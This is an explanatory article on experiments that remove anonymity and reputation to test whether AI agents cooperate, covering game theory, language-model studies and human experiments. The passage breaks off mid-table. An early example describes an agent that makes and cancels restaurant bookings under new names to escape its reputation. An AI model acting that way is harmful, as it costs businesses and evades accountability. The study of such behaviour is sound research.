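# Anonymity and Reputation Removal as Tests of AI Agents' Cooperation

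## Cooperation, reputation and what anonymity takes away

AI agents are programs that choose actions on their own to pursue a goal. Researchers often test whether these agents cooperate by having them play short games for points. In many of these games, each agent knows whom it faces and how that partner treated others before. In a removal test, researchers run the same game again without some of that knowledge, for instance by hiding the agents' names or assuring them that nobody will learn what they chose. The difference in cooperation between the two versions measures how much it depended on others knowing who the agents were or what they did.

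The issue is also practical. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to book a restaurant table, makes many reservations and cancels most of them at the last minute. A restaurant that recognises the agent can turn it away next time, but not if the agent uses a new name for every booking.

### Three social dilemmas

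A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. Dawes (1980) set out these two conditions in *Social Dilemmas* and illustrated them with pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when residents were supposed to cycle or walk. One car adds almost nothing to the pollution, so each resident is better off driving, but if they all drive, they are all worse off than if none had.

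The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker named it in 1950, according to the entry on economic games in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (not cooperate). With the payoffs in Milinski (2016), *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, two cooperators earn €3 each and two defectors earn €1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns €5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player €5 instead of €3 if the partner cooperates, and €1 instead of nothing if the partner defects. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they earn €1 each instead of the €3 each they would have earned by cooperating.

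In the donation game (some papers call it the donor game), only one player decides at a time. A donor may give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. With c = 2 and b = 4, refusing saves the donor 2 and deprives the recipient of 4, so within that round it is always better for the donor and worse for the pair. If two players each act once as donor and once as recipient, their combined payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma. Both end with 2 if both give, and both end with 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver ends with −2 and the other with 4. The game suits the study of reputation because only the donor can help in a given round, so anything the donor gets in return has to come later or from somebody else.

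The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Milinski's version, each of four players puts either €1 or nothing into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, regardless of who paid.

| Players who pay | Pot after doubling | Share for each player | Net gain of a payer | Net gain of a non-payer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | €8 | €2.00 | €1.00 | – |
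| 3 | €6 | €1.50 | €0.50 | €1.50 |
| 2 | €4 | €1.00 | €0.00 | €1.00 |
| 1 | €2 | €0.50 | −€0.50 | €0.50 |
| 0 | €0 | €0.00 | – | €0.00 |

Each euro a player puts in the pot is doubled and split equally among all four players, so the player gets only 50 cents back. A player therefore always saves 50 cents by keeping the euro, but if everyone does so, the group earns nothing. A player who takes a share without paying is a free rider.

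### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Cooperation can still benefit a player if the game lasts more than one round. Direct reciprocity means helping someone because that person may help or harm you later. Its best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. It won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in 1979. Tit for tat works only if the same two players meet repeatedly and each knows that the other is the same partner as before.

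Indirect reciprocity does not require the same two players to meet again. A player helps because others will learn of it and treat the helper accordingly. Milinski quotes David Haig of Harvard University on the difference: "For direct reciprocity you need a face, for indirect reciprocity you need a name." *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes the two by memory, with direct reciprocity drawing on what one individual remembers about another and indirect reciprocity on what a whole group remembers.

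Reputation is what others know or believe about a player's past conduct and use when they decide how to treat that player. It can range from years of gossip to a single number. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, used a number called the image score. Every player starts at 0. A donor gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing, while the recipient's score doesn't change. Each strategy in their model is a threshold k, where the donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k and refuses otherwise.

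Suppose Ada, Ben, Cem and Dora play the donation game with c = 2 and b = 4, and everyone can see all the scores. Ada, Ben and Cem use the threshold k = 0, while Dora never helps anyone.

| Round | Donor | Recipient and current score | Donor's choice | Donor's new score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ada | Ben, 0 | helps | +1 |
| 2 | Dora | Cem, 0 | refuses | −1 |
| 3 | Cem | Ada, +1 | helps | +1 |
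| 4 | Ben | Dora, −1 | refuses | −1 |

Ada paid 2 in the first round and got 4 in the third from Cem, whom Ada had never helped. Dora saved 2 in the second round and missed out on 4 in the last. No pair met twice, so direct reciprocity did not affect either outcome.

Ben's score is arguably unfair. Ben refused only because Dora had refused before, but the two now have the same score, so the next donor with a threshold of 0 will turn Ben away too. Under an alternative rule that Milinski discusses, called standing, a refusal does not harm the donor's reputation if the recipient had lost good standing. Standing requires a longer record, because an observer has to know what Dora did to judge Ben's refusal, and what Cem had done before that to judge Dora's. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that a community's social norm consists of an assessment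 rule for updating reputations and an action rule for responding to them. How much harm a shortened record does will depend on which rules the players use.

### Four things an experimenter can remove

In this context, a player is anonymous if those who meet it later cannot link it to its earlier actions. *Anon Terminology v0.13*, a document on terms for privacy research, similarly describes anonymity as unlinkability between an item, such as a message, and a subject's identifier. A player with a lasting pseudonym is therefore not anonymous, even if nobody knows its legal name, because its reputation stays attached to the pseudonym. An action that everyone sees can still be anonymous if nobody can tell later who took it.

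An experimenter can hide the partner's identity. If all four players wear the same mask, Ben doesn't know that his partner in round 4 is Dora. The group may remember that someone refused Cem, but they can't tell who it was. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) manipulates identity in this way, with people and with artificial agents.

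Experimenters can also keep the players' names but remove the partner's record. Ben then knows that his partner is Dora but has no record of what Dora did. Another option is to shorten the record. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, a donor sees the recipient's most recent donation, then what the receiver of that donation had given in the round before, and so on for at most three steps back, but never sees two acts by the same recipient.

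Reputation also depends on how information about an action spreads. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, distinguish private monitoring, in which only the donor and the recipient see the donor's action, from public monitoring, in which the whole group sees it. Gossip falls between the two because only the donor and recipient see the action, but the recipient sends everyone a message about it, which may be false. Nowak and Sigmund also limit information in one version of their model. A few randomly chosen onlookers see each encounter, so different people can assign different scores to the same player, and a stranger counts as 0. If only Cem had seen Dora's refusal and he had no way to report it, Ben would have assumed a score of 0 in round 4 and helped.

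The last element that can be removed is the effect of a player's choice on that player's own reputation. The partner still has a name and a record, and the player still receives reports about the partner, but the player's own choice is not recorded.

An experiment by Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, isolates the effect of putting a model's own reputation at stake. A language model plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger and sees the stranger's public score, between −5 and +5, and a short list of the stranger's recent moves. In half of the trials, the prompt states that the model's choice will be recorded, move its own score up or down by one point, and be visible to future opponents. In the other half, it states that the choice is anonymous and "will not be recorded". The payoffs, the stranger's score and the stranger's history have the same form in both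 halves. A model that still favours high-scoring strangers in the anonymous trials is using reputation as information about the partner. If it also cooperates less in those trials, then part of its cooperation in the recorded trials was a response to the prospect of being judged.

Jung and colleagues also built a game with nearly the opposite arrangement. Five agents play each other in pairs, ten rounds per pair, over a series of episodes. They receive the moves from earlier episodes without the players' identities, so no agent can connect its current partner to any of those moves, and partner-specific reputation is impossible. Direct reciprocity is still possible within each ten-round match, because the partner stays the same.

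Some of these elements are harder to remove separately than others. The consequence can be removed alone, but removing identity usually removes most of the other elements too, because if nobody can recognise Dora, others can't use Dora's record and Dora's next refusal has no consequence for Dora. A drop in cooperation under full anonymity therefore doesn't show which missing element caused it, and finding out requires a narrower design. Milinski describes one for human players by Semmann and colleagues, in which each person had two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over into a later game where reputation mattered.

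### How the two kinds of agent come to play

A reinforcement-learning agent starts out knowing nothing about the game. On each step, a neural network turns the agent's observation into an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely. The designer decides which events are rewarded and leaves the strategy open. In Clean Up, the game that Hughes and colleagues use, five agents move around a small two-dimensional world with an orchard and a river. An agent receives one unit of reward for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of the apples, and beyond a certain level none grow. An agent can clean the river but collects no apples while it does so, which makes Clean Up a public goods game, though one where agents must also walk between the river and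 the orchard. Each agent has its own network and learns from its own experience, and the best strategy for one agent changes as the other four learn. Later rewards count for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Hughes and colleagues chose, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37 percent of an apple now. Reputation can influence such an agent only if the agent can observe who did what and its rewards depend on that. Rewards can come to depend on reputation through how other agents respond, as in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where agents learn from encounters with randomly chosen partners how to take reputations into account. The designer can also write this dependence directly into the reward, as Hughes and colleagues do.

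A language-model agent has already been trained, mostly on human writing, and its network usually does not change while it plays. A program describes the game in text and extracts the agent's move from its written reply. Vallinder and Hughes give their agents a general prompt with the rules: everyone starts with 10 units of a resource, the recipient gets twice whatever the donor gives up, and the goal is to hold as many units as possible after the final round. A second prompt before each donation describes the current situation. In one example, the agent holds 74 units, and its partner, named 1_3, holds 56 and gave away 60 percent of its resources in the previous round. Zhu and colleagues' agents also have a written memory of their own experience and a log of public messages, both of which grow during the game. For agents like these, a partner's reputation is a few lines of text that an experimenter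 can delete, which makes the tests easy to run. The results are somewhat harder to interpret because, as Vallinder and Hughes point out, the same game may have appeared in the model's training data, and the model may be repeating a familiar answer. Some of the models are chat models, which answer directly, and others are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

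### What remains when reputation no longer pays

An agent that cares only about its own points, and understands the game, should stop cooperating when a good reputation no longer earns it points. People might not stop. Dawes writes that many of us would not rob a bank even if we were sure to get away with it and no friend or neighbour would ever know. We would gain money from the robbery, but altruism, social norms and conscience also affect what we value, and they do not depend on an audience. Whether anything in an artificial agent plays a comparable part is an empirical question, and removing the audience is one way to investigate it.

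A convenient way to summarize such a comparison is to divide the cooperation rate without reputation by the rate with it, which gives the surviving share. If agents cooperate in 80 percent of encounters when others can track them and in 20 percent when others cannot, the surviving share is one quarter. This ratio can mislead when agents rarely cooperated to begin with, since it is one half both for a fall from 4 percent to 2 percent and for a fall from 80 percent to 40 percent. Both rates therefore need to be reported with it.

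## What game theory predicts when reputation is removed

Game theory provides a benchmark for these comparisons by predicting what a player that cares only about its own points would do with and without a reputation. These predictions are equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A subgame perfect equilibrium also requires that no player can gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points reached only after somebody has defected. This stricter requirement matters here because a threat to shun defectors deters nobody unless the others would carry it out.

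### Patience

Suppose players in the donation game see everyone's actions, alternate between donor and recipient, and have a new partner each round. The game has no known end, and players discount later payoffs by a factor of γ per round. Zhu and colleagues analyse a strategy called grim trigger, in which donors help until someone refuses, after which all donors refuse forever.

A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The value of this stream is

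−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (−c + γb)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (−c + γb)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses to help loses nothing now but never receives help again. The donor then has no reason to help others later, so refusing yields a total payoff of 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for γ is one third. Cooperating forever is worth about 8.9 points at γ = 0.9 and about 0.67 at γ = 0.5, still above 0. At γ = 0.2 it is worth −0.42, so a selfish donor refuses even though everybody is watching. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the discount factor can also stand for the probability that the game continues. Helping is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three.

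If the players know which round is the last, cooperation fails however patient they are. A donor in the last round has nothing to gain from a good reputation and refuses to give. Everyone can foresee this, so a good reputation has no value in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that defection in every round is then the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even when everyone sees everything. They count Vallinder and Hughes's donor game among these finite games, so any cooperation in it departs from the prediction for selfish players even before an experimenter removes reputation.

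### The chance that a donor knows

Patience doesn't sustain cooperation if later donors never learn what a player did. Nowak and Sigmund represented this with q, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's image score. In a population of discriminators, who help unless they know the recipient has a bad score, a player who gives once and receives once ends with b − c. A lone defector gives nothing and gets help only from donors who don't know its score, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Discriminators do better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to qb > c.

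| Chance q of knowing the score | Discriminator's payoff (b = 3, c = 1) | Defector's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |

At q = 0, the condition would require c to be negative, so no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation. As q falls toward 0, cooperation should stop at a threshold rather than shrink in proportion to the information. Cutting q from 1 to 0.5 should make no difference to selfish players, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.2 should end cooperation. If a test removes only some of the reputation information and finds no effect, q may have stayed above the threshold.

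If a refusal permanently damages a player's reputation and each later donor knows about it with probability q, adding discounting to the same comparison combines the two conditions into γqb ≥ c. At γ = 0.6, donors would need to know the score at least 56 percent of the time.

These conditions do not apply to a player that can discard its name, like the restaurant-booking agent that uses a new one each time, even where the records are perfect. Wolitzky describes a remedy from Friedman and Resnick, who studied pseudonyms that are easy to replace. Newcomers always cooperate, but established players sometimes defect against them. This penalizes players for changing names, but it also penalizes honest newcomers.

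### Why a simple score is not enough

The condition qb > c compares discriminators with defectors and leaves out players who help everyone, who are a problem for image scoring. In the earlier example, Ben refused to help Dora because of her bad score and lost a point himself. If he had helped, he would have lost c but kept the good score that brings him b in the next round. Helping Dora is therefore better for Ben whenever γb > c, the same condition that makes helping anyone worthwhile.

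Under image scoring, discriminators lower their own scores when they refuse to help players with bad scores. This does no damage as long as nobody makes mistakes, because nobody has a bad score and discriminators behave exactly like unconditional helpers. But if a player means to help and fails, its score falls, discriminators refuse to help it, and their scores fall too. Unconditional helpers keep their good scores and receive more help, so they gradually replace the discriminators. Once few players are left who refuse defectors, defectors can exploit the helpers and take over. *A tale of two defectors* shows that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity when players make errors, whereas a strategy based on standing can.

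Wolitzky gives a more general argument about records that contain only a player's own acts. With such a record, helping raises a donor's future payoff by the same amount whether the recipient is good or bad. In the donation game, a donor will help good recipients only if this gain is at least c, and refuse bad ones only if it is at most c. Both conditions hold only if the gain is exactly c, which leaves the donor indifferent between helping and refusing.

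A reputation rule works better if it lets donors refuse recipients with bad reputations without losing their own good ones, as the standing rule does. The norm in *Stern-Judging* gives donors a good reputation for refusing a bad recipient and a bad reputation for helping one.

| What a donor with a good reputation does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a good recipient | Score rises | Good | Good |
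| Refuses a good recipient | Score falls | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Score rises | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Score falls | Good | Good |

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts how Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, now known as the leading eight. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, cooperation approaches 100 percent in a population that adopts any of them. All eight need some information about the recipient of each past act. An experimenter can therefore undermine cooperation without hiding names or any player's own acts. Deleting what the partner knew about its earlier partners turns the standing norm into image scoring.

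Groups need even more information. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled public goods games in which three players drawn from an infinitely large population know each other's reputations. They found 128 combinations of norm and strategy that kept payoffs above 90 percent of the maximum and remained stable even when the pot was multiplied by only 1.1. In all of them, players contribute if both others have a good reputation, and a player with a good reputation withholds if exactly one of the others has a bad one. Players who know their group's average reputation but not whether it contains a bad member couldn't follow this rule.

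Always defecting was stable under every norm examined. Twelve of the 128 combinations also have a tipping point. If too few players have good reputations, almost everyone ends up with a bad one and cooperation disappears. In such a population, cooperation might not return when an experimenter removes information and later restores it, so the order of the two conditions could affect the result.

### Private monitoring and gossip

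Zhu and colleagues prove that under private monitoring, defection in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even if the game never ends. The donor's choice can't affect the donor's future, because other agents don't see it and, by assumption, respond only to public information. The recipient does see it, but under the rules of the game the two never meet again. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c now and changes nothing later, so refusing is better in every round.

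Gossip can restore cooperation. If recipients truthfully announce what each donor did, donors can use the announcements in place of direct observation, and the condition for cooperation is again γ ≥ c/b. However, recipients have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, because they won't meet the donor again and the announcement doesn't affect their own payoff.

Gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation, because universal defection remains an equilibrium. If all donors ignore the announcements, a good report brings no benefit, so nobody gains by helping. Cooperation also collapses if all recipients lie. Experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium language models reach, and a later section describes some by Zhu and colleagues.

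Their proof for gossip has a weakness similar to the flaw in image scoring. In the strategy they propose, donors refuse to help anyone whom a recipient has reported for defecting. But a truthful recipient will report that refusal as a defection too, so a donor who punishes a defector loses its good reputation. A patient donor would therefore rather help the defector. This makes no difference while everyone cooperates, but a rule that excuses justified refusals would make the threat of punishment more credible.

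### How anonymous strangers can still cooperate

Earlier results in economics appear to show the opposite. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) extends this to large populations whose members can't recognise their opponents.

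Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) sets out the model that both used. In each round, an even number of players form random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. Players see what happens in their own pair, but not who their partner is or what other pairs do. They follow a contagion strategy, which means they start by cooperating and defect in every later round once they or a partner has defected. If Ada defects against Ben, Ben then defects against Cem, and Cem against Dora. The defections may eventually reach Ada, although the other players don't know she started them.

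A small example shows how this can deter a selfish player. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each in a round, a lone defector earns 3, and two defectors earn nothing. Suppose there are only four players and Ada defects against Ben. In the next round, Ada has a one-in-three chance of meeting Ben again and earning nothing. Otherwise Ada earns another 3 from Cem or Dora, while Ben defects against the other one, and after that nobody cooperates. Adding up the discounted payoffs, Ada does better by never defecting if γ is at least about 0.54. Anonymous players can therefore still cooperate, but they need more patience than two players who always meet each other, for whom the threshold is one third. With six players, the threshold is about 0.61.

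The threshold rises with the size of the group because the contagion takes longer to get back to the first defector. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so reaching half the population takes at least 9 rounds in a group of 1,000 and at least 19 in a group of a million. Wolitzky describes the resulting requirement as quite permissive, since the time grows only with the logarithm of the population.

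Pei explains two weaknesses in Kandori's version. First, a player who has just suffered a defection might prefer to keep cooperating, because that slows the contagion and leaves more cooperators to profit from later. The threat to retaliate is credible only if a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector, and in large populations that loss would have to be implausibly high. Second, a single defection, even a mistaken one, eventually destroys all cooperation in the community.

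Ellison solved both problems by making the punishment milder. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they forgive past defections and start cooperating again. Frequent forgiveness makes a player more willing to pass on a defection, since the contagion will end soon, but also more willing to start one. Ellison sets the chance of forgiveness so that a player who has seen no defection is just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once others are defecting, spreading defection to one more player reduces a player's own future payoffs by less, so a player who has seen a defection strictly prefers to pass it on.

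Very patient players can do without the random number by treating the rounds as several separate games. For example, a defection in round 1 might affect only rounds 11, 21, 31 and so on. Each of these games has a lower effective discount factor, which softens the punishment in a similar way. The version with forgiveness also still works when players make rare, independent mistakes.

### Which assumptions reconcile the results

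The proof for private monitoring and the contagion results differ mainly in what Ben can do after Ada defects. Zhu and colleagues assume that agents respond only to public information, so Ben's experience does not affect how he treats others. In Kandori's and Ellison's models, Ben responds to his experience by defecting against everyone, which spreads the punishment.

Contagion can occur even if no pair meets twice. In the donation game, Ada could refuse Ben, Ben could refuse Cem, Cem could refuse Dora, and Dora could refuse Ada. But if the game never ends, players can keep avoiding earlier partners only if there is an endless supply of new ones. Wolitzky explains that in an infinite population with random pairs, a chain of defections is very unlikely to return to the player who started it soon enough to matter to that player. Contagion therefore needs a finite population, players who are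 patient enough given the population's size, and no known last round.

Cooperation among anonymous players also needs nearly everyone to be willing to cooperate. Wolitzky reports a theorem by Sugaya and Wolitzky in which each player has a small, fixed probability of being a type that always defects. If the population is large enough, average payoffs in every Nash equilibrium of the anonymous game are close to those of universal defection, however patient the players are. This is because a selfish player who switches to permanent defection only raises the number of permanent defectors from, say, 50 to 51. The others can hardly notice the difference, so they can't make the switch unprofitable.

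Letting players recognise each other does not always make cooperation possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain the same negative result even when everyone knows their partner's name, if the population is so large that two particular players rarely meet. Each player sees only one action per round, so learning about all the others takes too long. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can share their opinions of everyone else before they play. In a large population, preventing this gossip may therefore reduce cooperation as much as hiding names does.

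The prediction that cooperation falls to zero is therefore most reliable when the population is large, the game has an announced end, or some agents always defect. A group of five, as in Clean Up, is small enough that patient, selfish agents could in principle keep cooperating without knowing who anyone is.

### What four kinds of agent would do

For a selfish agent outside these small, patient groups, the share of cooperation that survives should be 0. The share is undefined if the agents never cooperated to begin with, which the theory also allows because universal defection is an equilibrium even with full records. For agents with other aims, the prediction depends on what the experimenter removes.

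The table compares four simplified agents. The payoff maximizer cares only about its own points. The second agent wants others to think well of it, whether or not that earns points. The third helps everyone. The last habitually helps partners with a good score. It formed this habit when doing so earned points, and it doesn't check whether it still does.

| What the experimenter does | Payoff maximizer | Wants a good name | Helps unconditionally | Follows a habit |
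| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hides all identities | Refuses | Refuses, because nobody can give it credit | Helps | Depends on its default when it sees no score |
| Deletes all records but keeps the names | Refuses | Helps if it cares what the recipient thinks | Helps | Depends on its default when it sees no score |
| Stops gossip, so that only the recipient learns of the act | Refuses | Helps if it cares what the recipient thinks | Helps | Depends on its default when it sees no score |
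| Makes the agent's own choice anonymous but still shows the partner's score | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Helps partners with a good score, as before |
| Announces the last round but keeps names and records | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps partners with a good score, as before |

The column for the payoff maximizer is based on the assumption that contagion can't sustain cooperation. If it can, the maximizer might keep helping when identities, records or gossip disappear, but not when the last round is known.

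No single removal distinguishes all four agents. An agent that wants a good name behaves like a payoff maximizer when its own choice is anonymous, but unlike the maximizer, it keeps helping after the experimenter announces the last round. The unconditional helper and the habit follower both help partners with good scores when their choices are anonymous. To tell them apart, an experimenter would also have to show them a partner with a bad score, whom only the unconditional helper would help. Real agents may mix these types, and other causes can produce similar behaviour, so even a clear match with one column may not identify a motive.

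## What anonymity does to cooperation among people

People who lose their reputation in these games usually cooperate less, but they rarely stop altogether. How far cooperation falls depends on what the experimenter removes, and two experiments with the same rules produced quite different results. Most participants were university students who kept what they earned, so helping others cost them real money.

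### Responding to a partner's score

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, turned Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model of image scoring into a game for 79 people. Each player had six chances to give money to an anonymous recipient whose earlier choices as a donor they could see. The rules excluded direct reciprocity, so a donor could gain only from players other than the recipient. Recipients who got money had higher image scores, on average, than those who got nothing.

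Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020), in *Cooperation through image scoring*, repeated the experiment with six groups of ten people and compared each recipient's score with the group's average in that round. Recipients who got a donation were on average 0.92 points above the group's average, and those who didn't were 0.46 below it. The result is somewhat fragile. When they analysed each decision separately, the effect was statistically significant only if they left out 11 players who always or never gave. The effect also held only for scores relative to the group's average, although donors saw the plain scores.

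In both experiments, donors who gave also improved their own scores. They may have wanted to reward a generous person, to protect their own standing, or both. To separate these motives, an experimenter has to take the donor's score away.

### Taking away the donor's own score

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004), in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game*, did this by giving only half of the players a public score at a time. They ran five sessions in Zurich, each with 16 students who played the donation game for 80 rounds. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15, and each point was worth a tenth of a Swiss franc. The computer drew new pairs every round and chose the donor at random. Half of the students had a public score in the first 40 rounds and the other half in the last 40, and everyone knew this from the start.

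A player's score was how often they had helped in their last five turns as a donor. Some players had no score. As donors, they could still see the score of a recipient who had one, but later donors would not learn what they had chosen. The table gives the share of donors who helped. It includes recipients with a score only if they had already made five choices.

| | Recipient has a score | Recipient has no score |
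| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor has a score | 74% | 69% |
| Donor has no score | 37% | 32% |

Students helped about twice as often when they had a score of their own. Each student played both with and without a score, so differences between students can't explain the gap. Whether the recipient had a score made little difference on average, because donors treated recipients without a score roughly as if they had an average record.

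Selfish players should never help in any of the four situations, because everyone knew the game would end after round 80. Yet almost a third of donors helped even when neither player had a score, so nobody could judge the recipient or later reward the donor. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that donors may have been altruistic or wanted to increase the total payoff, since helping turns 6 points into 15. They also mention that the same 16 people kept meeting, so a donor could in principle profit from encouraging others to help.

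The effect of having a score varied widely between people. Of the 80 students, 20 never helped without a score but did so several times with one. Another 23 mostly helped at least twice as often when they had a score, 21 helped somewhat more often, and 16 showed no clear difference. Those 16 included four students who always helped and one who never did.

Many students also seem to have helped about as often as would earn them the most points. Given how donors behaved, a player who kept a record of four helpful choices out of five could expect to earn 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.39 for three out of five and 1.92 for a perfect record. The perfect record earned less than four out of five because the extra help used up more points than it brought in. The most common record was four out of five when players had a public score and zero out of five, at about 40 percent of cases, when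 they did not.

Donors without a score still responded to the recipient's score. By a simple linear estimate, they were between 49 and 93 percentage points more likely to help a recipient with a perfect record than one who had never helped, depending on the session. The range for donors with a score was 30 to 62 points. Unlike Ben in the earlier example, a donor without a score has no score to lower by refusing an ungenerous recipient. The difference between the two kinds of donor was no longer reliable when the analysis included recipients with shorter records.

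People are generous partly to build their own reputations and partly in response to what they know about the other person.

### Carrying a name from one game to the next

A reputation gained in one game can also benefit its owner in another. *Strategic investment in reputation* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2004) reports the two-pseudonym experiment mentioned earlier. That experiment grew out of a study in which the same researchers had 114 first-year students in Hamburg play two games in groups of six.

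In the public goods rounds of that earlier study, each player could pay 2.50 German marks into a pot. The researchers doubled the pot and split it six ways, so contributing cost a player a net 1.67 marks. In the helping rounds, a donor could pay 2.50 marks to give another player 4 marks. Before the donor decided, everyone saw how the recipient had behaved in both games.

Ten groups alternated between the two games, and their contributions to the pot stayed high. Nine other groups started with eight public goods rounds in a row, and their contributions fell, as they usually do in this game. Every group finished with four more public goods rounds, but the researchers told only about half of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions dropped in the informed groups and held up in the others. Players kept their pseudonyms and could still see each other's choices, so an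 agent that wanted a good name for its own sake would have kept contributing even in the informed groups, where a good name could no longer earn it anything.

Another possible explanation was that switching between two games may have overloaded the players and made them cooperate without much thought, in which case the announcement would have ended the overload too. To rule this out, Semmann and colleagues gave each of 120 students two pseudonyms. The students used the first in all helping rounds and some public goods rounds, and the second only in the remaining public goods rounds. Future donors would see only what a player had done under the first name.

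After ten introductory rounds, ten groups played ten public goods rounds under the first name and then five under the second. They contributed 63 percent of the time under the first name and 44 percent under the second. Another ten groups used the names in the opposite order, and the rates were 66 and 48 percent.

No helping round took place during those 15 rounds, but the players didn't know this in advance, so the possibility of one was enough to raise contributions. Each contribution now cost a player 83 euro cents after their share of the pot, while a gift in a helping round was worth €2. For a player who expected only one more helping round, contributing would have paid off only if it raised their chance of getting help by at least 42 percentage points. With several helping rounds ahead, a smaller increase would have been enough.

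The researchers also made sure that even they couldn't tell who was who. Each student picked a cable from a tangle of identical ones to connect their answer buttons, and after the game the researchers mixed the cables up again in front of everyone. They did this because earlier work by Hoffman and colleagues suggested that people cooperate more if they don't fully believe they are anonymous. Fear of the experimenter therefore probably doesn't explain the cooperation that remained under the second name.

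But the second name didn't make players completely anonymous. It appeared beside their choices on the screen, and the same six people stayed together, so players could remember how each pseudonym had behaved and respond in the next public goods round. Semmann and colleagues add that playing the two games together might have raised cooperation by itself. The experiment removed the link to the helping game, and the remaining 44 to 48 percent doesn't measure what people would do with no reputation at all.

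Donors in such games might also be returning a favour, since the recipient's contributions to the pot had benefited them too. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2005), in *Reputation is valuable within and outside one's own social group*, tested this with 228 students in sets of 12. Two groups of six each played their own public goods game, then exchanged half of their members for the helping rounds. Players who had refused to pay into their pot were less likely to get help afterwards. Whether the donor came from the same public goods group, and so had lost money through the refusal, made no detectable difference. Nearly half of the students said afterwards that they hadn't been aware of whether their partner came from their own public goods group. Donors apparently responded to the record on the screen rather than to how the person had treated them. Here too, contributions fell after the researchers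 announced that there would be no more helping rounds.

### Anonymous cooperation that pays

Cooperation that survives without a reputation can be selfish. In another experiment by the same three researchers, 280 students in groups of 14 played an optional public goods game. In each round, the computer picked six players, who each chose between taking a safe €1.25 and joining the game. Those who joined could pay €1.25 into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 3.6 and shared among everyone who had joined. The screen showed how many people had made each choice but not who they were.

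Over 30 later rounds, about 30 percent of players contributed, 38 percent joined without contributing and the rest stayed out. Nobody could build a reputation, but contributions continued because the return on them depended on group size. Each euro a player contributed brought back only 60 cents if all six players joined, but €1.20 if only three did. When free riders became common, more players stayed out and took the safe payment, so the groups shrank and contributing became profitable again. That attracted new free riders, restarting the cycle. Players had to decide before knowing how many others had joined, so they couldn't be certain that a contribution would be profitable.

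Kandori and Ellison showed that contagion is another way anonymous players can gain by cooperating. In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) set up a game where this should be easy. They put 160 Purdue University students into groups of four to play the prisoner's dilemma, with new random pairs in every round. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing.

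If everybody cooperates throughout, each player can expect to earn 500 points. If the other three follow the contagion strategy, a player who defects from the start can expect only about 239. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 44 percent, and the actual chance was well above that, at 95 percent. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and the students had no way to agree on which one to play.

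Each student played five of these games, always with new people, under one of four conditions.

| What the students knew or could do | Cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| No names; they saw only the choices in their own pair | 59.5% |
| No names; they saw all choices in their group | 58.6% |
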